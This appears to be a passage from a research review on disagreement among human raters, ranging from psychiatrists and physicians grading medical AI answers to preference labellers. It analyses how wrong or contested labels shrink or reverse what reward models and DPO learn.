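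The philosophies explain the harm scores less well. Jafari and colleagues say Rater C saw the most potential for harm, because Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm factors. But in the rubric, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", so Rater C saw the least. Rater C was the most lenient of the three psychiatrists about harm, despite being the strictest about empathy and boundaries.

### Suicide and self-harm

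Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm. In their figures, though, answers that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher average distance from the mean, at 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest of the ten categories, at 0.461. But seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm, although these topics made up only a fifth of the set.

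The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). It is less certain than the interval suggests, because it compares one of the highest categories with the lowest. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how firmly an AI should direct someone in danger. Their explanation is plausible, and it is worrying if developers need the most reliable labels for these answers.

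### What three raters can establish

Three raters are enough to show that trained psychiatrists can apply one rubric in consistently different ways. Each rated 360 answers, and their average scores differ by far too much to be due to chance. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and want other panels to repeat the study.

Three raters can't establish how common each approach is among psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose raters with different specialties and orientations, which probably increased disagreement. The result for boundaries also depends heavily on Rater C, without whom the largest gap between average scores would have been 0.28 points instead of 1.69.

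The narrow confidence intervals around the correlations do not remove this problem, because they reflect the number of answers, not the number of psychiatrists. If psychiatrists' standards follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their spread runs from about half to about six times the spread seen among three raters. No psychiatrist graded the same answer twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their own grades.

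### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses much more specific criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Meeting a criterion adds up to 10 points, or subtracts up to 10 if the criterion describes something misleading.

OpenAI also had physicians grade some of the answers, to check its automated grader against their judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician decided whether an answer met one of 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. A case is one answer judged against one criterion. There were 29,511 cases, and 94% of them were judged by exactly two physicians.

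The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement was therefore only about 0.37.

HealthBench reports agreement as a macro-F1 score, which averages the F-measures for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer label counts equally. The same percentages give a macro-F1 of 0.68. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports nearly the same figure, 0.681, between physicians in a random sample of 3,000 examples, and 0.707 between physicians and GPT-4.1, the automated grader. The higher score does not make GPT-4.1 a better judge than a physician, because a grader that reliably gives the label most physicians would give will match individual physicians more often than they match each other.

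### Dividing up the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know where the differences between labels came from. They scored each label as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a total variance of about 0.18. They then treated each label as a sum:

$$\text{label} = \text{overall average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{remainder}$$

The physician term is how much more or less often a particular physician says "met" than other physicians do. The criterion term is how much easier or harder a particular criterion is to meet. Whatever these two terms can't explain goes into the remainder. The last step is to estimate how much each term varies:

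| Term | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a fairly strict physician says "met" about 7 percentage points less often than average. The corresponding figure for criteria is 17 points. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

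The remainder in Borgohain and Mariathas's model includes real differences between answers, because the model has no term for the case itself. They treat all of it as a mixture of random error and physicians' different reactions to particular cases. If one answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may both mark the first as "met" and the second as "not met", and their labels add to the remainder even though they agree completely.

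As a rough estimate, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.37 means that two physicians share about 37% of the variance in their labels. The criteria account for about 16% of the total variance, so differences between answers that both physicians recognise account for about 21%. Counting those differences as explained reduces the unexplained variance from 81.8% to about 61%.

The 61% still includes both lasting differences between physicians, such as one physician's view that advice about a headache should always mention stroke, and random error, such as a misread answer. Researchers could separate the two only by asking physicians to grade the same cases again, which nobody did. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, so random error could be a large part of the 61%.

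The physician term can also miss stable differences because it measures general strictness. It would hardly detect someone who was strict about one criterion and lenient about another, as Rater C was with boundaries and harm. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, these standards accounted for roughly 8% of the variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. Adding general strictness would bring stable differences to about 10% of the variance, or about a sixth of the part that makes physicians disagree.

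### Missing information and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, Borgohain and Mariathas could use labels that described the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Physicians had assigned these labels in a separate process:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

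The odds of a split are about 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when information is missing and about 0.15 when there is no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives the published odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical uncertainty, the ratio was 1.01.

Physicians did not disagree more about questions that medicine can't answer. They were grading answers, and two physicians who know that the evidence is weak can easily agree that an answer should say so. But if a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning age, pregnancy or kidney disease, each physician has to imagine a patient. Rater B described the same difficulty in Jafari and colleagues' interviews: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

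Part of the difference may come from the criteria instead. The comparison did not adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and criteria about seeking more context caused the most disagreement of any group (30%). The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. More complete conversations would probably help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

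### Agreement on diagnoses

Clinicians also disagree about patients they have met. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, researchers tested the draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient as they normally would, then completed a checklist of symptoms. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

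*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the chance-corrected agreement for 23 diagnoses. These are some of the results for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
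| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | −0.004 |

Clinicians agreed on the mixed condition no more often than by chance. So a coder deciding whether "anxiety and depression" is one diagnosis or two may be relying on a distinction that psychiatrists can't draw reliably either.

Many patients had several disorders at once, which may explain some of the low values. One clinician might diagnose post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while a colleague attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. They would then disagree on three of the four diagnoses.

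Clinicians grading AI answers agreed with each other roughly as little as clinicians diagnosing depression and anxiety, even though the graders had the advantage of reading identical text. A patient may describe different symptoms to a second clinician a week later.

More structure can help clinicians agree on a diagnosis. *Navigating young minds* tested a Greek version of a structured psychiatric interview for children and reports kappas of 0.84 for major depression and 0.73 for generalised anxiety. The patients and clinicians were different, so the interview may not explain all of the gain. Still, the result suggests that clinicians can agree on these diagnoses when they collect the same information and weigh it the same way.

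### Why one group found stable differences

The psychiatrists and the HealthBench physicians agreed about equally often when compared on single factors and single criteria. HealthBench's overall figure of 0.37 is higher partly because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and physicians can agree that one is usually met and another usually isn't. Within a single criterion, chance-corrected agreement was roughly 0.25 to 0.3, judging from the published figures, compared with an average of 0.21 across the psychiatrists' eight factors. The two groups differed mainly in how they disagreed, and there are several possible reasons for this.

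The number of raters is probably one of them. One unusual rater can dominate the results from three psychiatrists but hardly affects the results from 186 physicians. OpenAI's physicians may well include people like Rater C. But a larger panel mainly makes an estimate more precise and doesn't remove stable differences between raters, so it can't explain the contrast unless Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists disagreed more than three psychiatrists usually would.

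The rating scale could also affect agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, a strict rater can give every answer a lower score. With a yes-or-no criterion, strict and lenient raters disagree only when an answer is good enough for one and not for the other. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that replacing general scores with small yes-or-no criteria raised an automated grader's intraclass correlation with six experts from 0.291 to 0.876. This does not show that the experts would agree more with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a correlation of 0.43 between clinicians who used graded scales on other medical tasks, so agreement on such scales is not always as low as it was among the psychiatrists.

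Experts may disagree more about mental health than about other medical subjects. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the mental health advice of 41 language models without an answer key, because experts disagree about what advice is appropriate. In HealthBench, though, how often physicians disagreed did not differ significantly between any two of 26 medical specialties.

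A third study provides stronger evidence that the subject does not fully explain the disagreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six mental health clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Their overall alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists.

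The wording of the criteria probably explains some of this difference. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians a form with 30 specific items, each with its own definition, and the items determined the ratings. One rule covered the issue that divided raters A and C: failing to disclose or remind users that it was an AI made a chatbot "suboptimal" but not, on its own, potentially harmful.

Other conditions also favoured agreement. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and were trained beforehand and given feedback after every 30 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour also varied more, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one, which left more room for agreement than a set of mostly safe answers. Even so, the most common disagreement was between those two categories. A single item could move a rating from best to worst, so two clinicians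 could give opposite ratings if they differed on one detail.

HealthBench's criteria are also fairly specific, but physicians did not reach high agreement when applying them. Differences between the criteria explained only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgment caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A precise criterion can stop raters from applying different general standards, as a disclosure rule would have done for boundaries, but physicians still have to decide whether a particular answer meets it. Most of the disagreement in HealthBench occurred in those decisions.

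## Whether preference labels show the same disagreement

The argument that people who choose between AI answers must disagree at least as much as clinical coders do depends on several premises, some much more certain than others. One premise is that words like "helpful" are vaguer than any code.

### From codes to preferences

Trained coders often disagree about the same text, as they did in every experiment, and this is the argument's safest premise. The argument also assumes that they disagree because they do not share concepts precisely. That is only partly true, since many of their mismatches involved different codes for much the same meaning. Preference raters cannot disagree in this way, because they pick an answer instead of assigning codes.

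It is probably true that raters' concepts are vaguer than coders', at least when the instructions are short. But vaguer concepts lead to more disagreement only if the two tasks are otherwise alike, and they aren't:

| Feature of the task | Clinical coders | Preference raters | Likely effect on raters' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Thousands of codes | Two answers, sometimes a tie | Higher, mostly through chance |
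| Ways to record one judgment | Often several | One | Higher |
| Rules | An official rulebook | Usually a shorter guideline | Lower |
| What they judge | Which facts a record states | Several qualities at once | Lower |
| How close the options are | Depends on the vocabulary | Depends on which answers the developer pairs | Either |

Preference raters can disagree because they weigh qualities differently, which clinical coders seldom do. If one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to follow, two raters can agree on both points and still choose different answers because one cares more about accuracy. But if one answer is better in every respect, both raters will choose it, whatever their priorities and whatever they mean by "helpful". The same raters could therefore agree almost perfectly when comparing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, and hardly at all when both answers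 come from the same model.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, also gives a theoretical reason to expect more agreement. It holds that the world's structure makes some concepts useful for almost any purpose, so different minds will converge on many of the same ones. The essay *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* points out that people could not communicate without a great deal of convergence, and that babies can work out a word's meaning from one to three examples. The coding studies are compatible with this, since a coder who records "disorder of colon" instead of "colitis" still shares nearly all the concepts needed to read the letter. But the essay suggests "human values" as a possible exception, and judgments of what is helpful or safe depend partly on values. People who share a concept can also draw its boundary in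 different places. The hypothesis is a reason to doubt that raters mean entirely different things by "helpful", but it doesn't predict how often they will choose the same answer.

### Agreement between raters

In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed on the better of two answers about 73% of the time, and a separate group agreed about 77% of the time. If each answer was equally likely to be preferred, chance-corrected agreement was about 0.45 to 0.55. The answers came from models far weaker than today's, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

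Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices between AI answers that Anthropic released the same year. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators. Wu's participants matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

Raters might disagree because of the answers, the raters themselves or the way the question is worded. To separate these causes, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students with an hour of training label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data in two ways. In one task the students rated each answer from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw both answers and chose one or neither. Two students judged each pair, and the same students did both tasks at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality"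 undefined.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned the ratings into choices by assuming that an annotator preferred the answer with the higher rating:

| Comparison | Same choice | Opposite choices | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, direct choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two annotators, choices from ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One annotator, direct choice and ratings | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

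In the remaining cases, one judgment was a tie and the other wasn't. When both annotators chose an answer, they chose the same one about 72% of the time, judging from the published percentages. This is close to the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, although developers often prefer them for that reason. More surprisingly, an annotator's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only about as often as it matched a colleague's direct choice (last row of the table). The five-point scale explains some of the mismatches, since someone who slightly prefers one answer may give both a 4, which counts as a tie. But on 12% of pairs, annotators chose one answer and rated the other higher, which is not far below the 14% to 19% on which two people made opposite choices. Much of the disagreement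 between people may therefore come from unstable individual judgments.

The pairs that annotators disagreed on also changed with the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if the two annotators' ratings were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two tasks was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that difficulty depends more on the task than on the pair. Since the same two people judged each pair in both tasks, a lasting difference of opinion should usually have appeared in both.

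However, this test is fairly rough, because a difference in strictness between annotators would produce disagreement in their ratings but not in their preferences. If one annotator rates both answers three points lower than a colleague does, the ratings count as ambiguous even though the two may prefer the same answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the same data. The models tended to agree with each other more than the human annotators did, but their preferences correlated only moderately with the annotators' preferences. Replacing the annotators with models would make the labels more consistent, but they might not reflect what people prefer.

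After correction for chance, the students agreed less than the two rheumatologists who coded single lines of diagnosis (0.40 compared with about 0.73). They agreed about as much as the companies that coded research questions, where the best pair agreed 44% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the difficulty of a pair of answers is hard to compare with the difficulty of a line of text. Still, it gives some support to the idea that preferences are no more consistent than codes, but little evidence that they are far less consistent.

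### Raters who score the same thing twice

A cleaner test of stability is to show someone the same material twice without changing the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored answers from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

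But answers to similar prompts do not always deserve similar scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring two different answers and may have been right to prefer one. Even the same answer can deserve a different score if the conversation before it was different.

Across all annotators, 136 of the 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, so the 56.4% doesn't mean that more than half of all pairs were. Many annotators may have had only one or two pairs, so a single mismatch could give them an inconsistency rate of 50% or 100%.

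The true rate of inconsistency in PRISM is uncertain because the 19.9% figure is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. The consistent pairs differed by less than 15 points, so the inconsistent ones would need an average gap of nearly 60. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs they examined most closely had an average gap of about 35. One of the published figures may be wrong.

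PluriHarms contained seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. One of these pairs, for example, consists of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. These four pairs produced more than half of the supposed inconsistencies.

The three pairs that they considered equivalent are better evidence. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Two of these pairs suggest different causes:

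| Equivalent requests | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, the averages are almost the same across versions, so individuals varied but the wording didn't push them in one direction, which looks like instability. For the reactor, one version seemed more dangerous to the group as a whole. Adding raters would average out the individual variation for the app, but it wouldn't remove the effect of wording for the reactor.

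Some repeated ratings in PRISM are hard to explain except as noise. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Others are easier to understand, such as when a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 identical cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming one on the spot. They inferred this from the content and the scores, without asking the annotators.

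They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and concluded that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Raters who don't notice a swap

People may also fail to recognise their own choices. In experiments on choice blindness, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Most people didn't notice. Wu tried the same thing with AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, then had to explain their choice for ten of them. The page for each explanation showed only one answer, which was the one they had selected in six cases and the one they had rejected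 in four.

The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In one case, a worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Language models sorted the explanations for the swapped pairs by which answer they seemed to describe, and their classifications were then checked by hand:

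| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

This does not mean that 91% of preferences are meaningless, because the workers chose before the swap, with both answers in front of them, and a company would have recorded those choices. Many may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Still, more explanations described the original choice than the swapped answer, so workers often remembered something about their choice. Nine workers who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed without complaining.

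The result is more worrying for checking labels. One way to measure label noise is to ask raters to review their own labels. But a rater who clicked on the wrong answer would see roughly what Wu's workers saw, a rejected answer presented as their choice. If raters see only that answer, they will probably miss most of these mistakes, and the estimate of label noise will be too low. A better test would be to ask them to compare both answers again without showing them their earlier choice.

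### Experts who judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether specialists have more settled opinions about their own field. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

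Because the two pairs talked separately, comparing them can show whether discussion produced more than a compromise within each pair. Baig and colleagues took each researcher's preferences between proposals and checked how often the researchers in the other pair agreed:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
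| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50%, so overall the researchers agreed with the other pair barely more often than chance before discussion, and discussion didn't help. Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. That gain is uncertain, because the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and the researchers could change their confidence ratings after talking. Discussion may have helped them recognise which judgments were reliable more than it improved the judgments themselves.

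Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these 92 preferences. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures come from pairs selected for being clear, so they are weak evidence of how often experts agree on an ordinary pair of proposals.

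Recordings of the discussions, which a language model sorted by cause, give some idea of why the researchers disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
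| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

If the sorting is right, misreading explains about one disagreement in six. In the ASSESS CT coding experiment, annotators' mistakes and gaps in knowledge made up 63% of the recorded causes. The researchers disagreed most often about what would work. An experiment could sometimes settle that, but not how much weight to give novelty relative to tractability. Like the psychiatrists who put safety or warmth first, two researchers can read a proposal carefully, agree on its strengths and still rank it differently.

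### Published noise rates

Published estimates often put the share of wrong preference labels at 20% to 40%. But a label can be wrong only if the pair has a right answer, and many pairs may not have one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. Two raters who had to choose could pick different dates without either making a mistake.

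Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge answers to value-laden local questions and let them accept as many as they liked. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority approval, which a forced choice would not have shown.

The 79% is weaker evidence of a shared view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, two or more answers would have won a majority for about 80% of prompts. The experiment shows that people found many answers acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones.

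Some noise rates don't measure human error directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when a model's predictions contradict them. The flagged share ranged from 1.4% to 47.8% across five datasets, and was 39.0% for HH-RLHF. People did not recheck the flagged labels.

The way the program handled HH-RLHF may explain most of the dataset's high rate. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of pairs in the training set, so the program apparently judged each answer separately. But the annotators had recorded only which of two answers was better. A good answer can lose to an excellent one, so anyone who saw only one of the answers would often guess wrongly whether it had won, even if the annotators had never made a mistake. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of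 the time, since half of the answers won.

A low disagreement rate does not prove that the labels are good either. If annotators often choose the longer answer when it is no better, a model trained on their labels can learn the same habit and will not detect the error.

Estimates based on agreement between people depend just as much on assumptions. For HH-RLHF, the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators is compatible with very different error rates:

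| Assumption | Share of annotators' labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| The researchers are always right | 37% |
| Both groups make independent mistakes equally often | About 25% |
| Nobody makes mistakes, but people split evenly on 74% of pairs | 0% |

Wu infers an annotator error rate of 10–15% from the same 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If every pair had one right answer, the researchers would then have to be wrong on at least 22% of pairs, more often than the annotators.

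## What wrong and contested labels do to a reward model

Nobody knows exactly what share of preference labels is wrong, but it is fairly easy to work out how a given share affects a reward model. Random mistakes weaken what the model learns but rarely reverse it. Systematic mistakes and disagreements between people with different standards can reverse it, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

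### Random flips

Suppose that raters who never slipped would choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, and that slips reverse a random fraction *e* of the labels. A label can favour A because the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or because the rater preferred B and slipped. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO learns *q* instead of *p*.

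Taking one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, *q* is on the same side of one half as *p*, so the better answer still wins. But its lead shrinks. This table shows the lead that a Bradley-Terry model would learn with unlimited data:

| Lead without slips | With 16% flips | With 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
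| 3 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.08 |

Flipped labels shrink large reward leads the most. If 16% of labels are flipped, no answer can lead another by more than 1.66 in log-odds, because at least 16% of the labels will go against it. An error rate of 16% is roughly what 73% agreement (InstructGPT's labelers) would imply if every disagreement came from an independent mistake. On the same assumption, 63% agreement (HH-RLHF) would imply an error rate of roughly 25%.

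Smaller leads take more labels to detect. If raters who never slip would choose A 60% of the time, A is 10 points above an even split. With *n* labels, the observed share typically misses its expected value by about 0.5/√*n*, so with about 100 labels the typical miss is 5 points, half of A's margin. If 25% of labels are flipped, A is only 5 points above an even split, and the same certainty takes 400 labels. Flipping a fraction *e* of the labels multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is about 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.2 at 16%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%.

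A real reward model learns from many different pairs, not from hundreds of labels for one pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same multiplier for that case, although their proof assumes a simplified model and a known flip rate. They also correct the training loss. If *L* is the loss for the recorded label and *L*′ is the loss for the opposite label, they use

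$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss the true labels would have given. The correction restores the size of the leads, but dividing by 1 − 2*e* also magnifies the random variation, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

The extra labels may not matter much to a developer who already has plenty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that when data is the limiting factor, the improvement a reward model can bring grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 75,000, the equivalent of flipping 25% of the labels, would reduce the improvement by only about 6%. They found the same pattern with noisy labels, but those labels came from a large reward model instead of people, and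 the simulated mistakes were mostly on close pairs.

These calculations assume that mistakes are equally common in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a formula with a separate error rate for each direction. Suppose that raters who prefer the shorter of two answers wrongly record the longer one 30% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough, and that raters who prefer the longer answer make the opposite mistake only 10% of the time. If 55% of raters really prefer the shorter answer, the share of labels in its favour is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.43. Most labels would then favour the longer answer, even though both error rates are well below one half, and collecting more labels would only make the wrong result look more certain.

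### Two groups with opposite standards

Disagreement between groups of raters can have the same effect without anyone making a mistake. Take the raters who disagree about whether a safe reply to a question about drug doses must send the user to a doctor. Suppose that the first group chooses this cautious reply over a direct answer 90% of the time, and the second group chooses it 10% of the time. The score that the reward model learns then depends on how many raters the developer hired from each group:

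| Raters from the first group | Labels for the cautious reply | Learned lead of the cautious reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.52 |

If 70% of raters came from the first group, 100 labels would measure the 66% to within about nine percentage points, and 10,000 labels to within about one. The larger sample estimates the mixture more precisely, but it doesn't bring the mixture closer to either group's opinion.

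The flip formula also gives exactly 66% for *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.3. A developer who mistook the disagreement for slips and corrected for them would recover the first group's 90% and erase the second group's opinion.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences, which it attributes partly to subjectivity and inconsistent judgments. The paper is right about subjectivity, but more data can help with inconsistency. If someone's answers vary at random from day to day, more labels will show which answer that person usually prefers.

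Some stable differences between raters, such as a general tendency to grade low, do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with comparisons on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Its reward model learns what score difference corresponds to each level. When every label was moved by one level, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. The model had adjusted the boundaries between levels, but it could not adjust in this way to raters who want opposite things.

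### Training on flipped labels

To test the theory in practice, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of its 160,800 training pairs. The models were DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% when 30% of the labels were swapped, and it fell to chance only when 50% were. The average gap between the preferred answer's score and the other answer's score shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that it halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

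The small effect on accuracy fits the formula, because random flips shrink leads without changing which answer is ahead. The formula also implies that leads should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, but Gemma's leads shrank less than that. This may be because each model trained on the data only once and may not have fully learned the original labels.

A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss two other effects of flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the model already chose a different answer from the model trained on unflipped labels on 11% of test pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The model also relied more on length, as the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped.

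Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels were flipped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random choice, and at 50% they did not improve at all. Even at 50%, the scores the reward model gave its chosen answers kept rising as it chose from more answers. The model trained on unflipped labels judged the answers in this test, which gave it an advantage over the others.

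Real mistakes are probably not spread evenly. Pan and colleagues point out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore flipped particular kinds of pairs, which they selected by features such as the length of the answers. They trained a small language model with DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset with much clearer differences between the two answers. The table compares the loss of accuracy with Wu's, in percentage points:

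| Labels flipped | Random flips, HH-RLHF | Concentrated flips, UltraFeedback | Concentrated flips, HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 12.8 | 25.6 |

The models and datasets differ, so not all of the gap comes from where the flips were. But on HH_Golden, the model had apparently learned the errors as if they were a rule about certain answers. A model that learned the flipped labels perfectly would get every test pair of the flipped kind wrong, and so lose about 30 points at 30% flips, which is close to the actual loss.

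Corrections that assume random flips work poorly here. With 20% of labels flipped, Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss raised accuracy on HH_Golden from 83.5% to 87.8%. With 40% flipped, it slightly lowered accuracy on HH_Golden and pushed accuracy on UltraFeedback below 50%.

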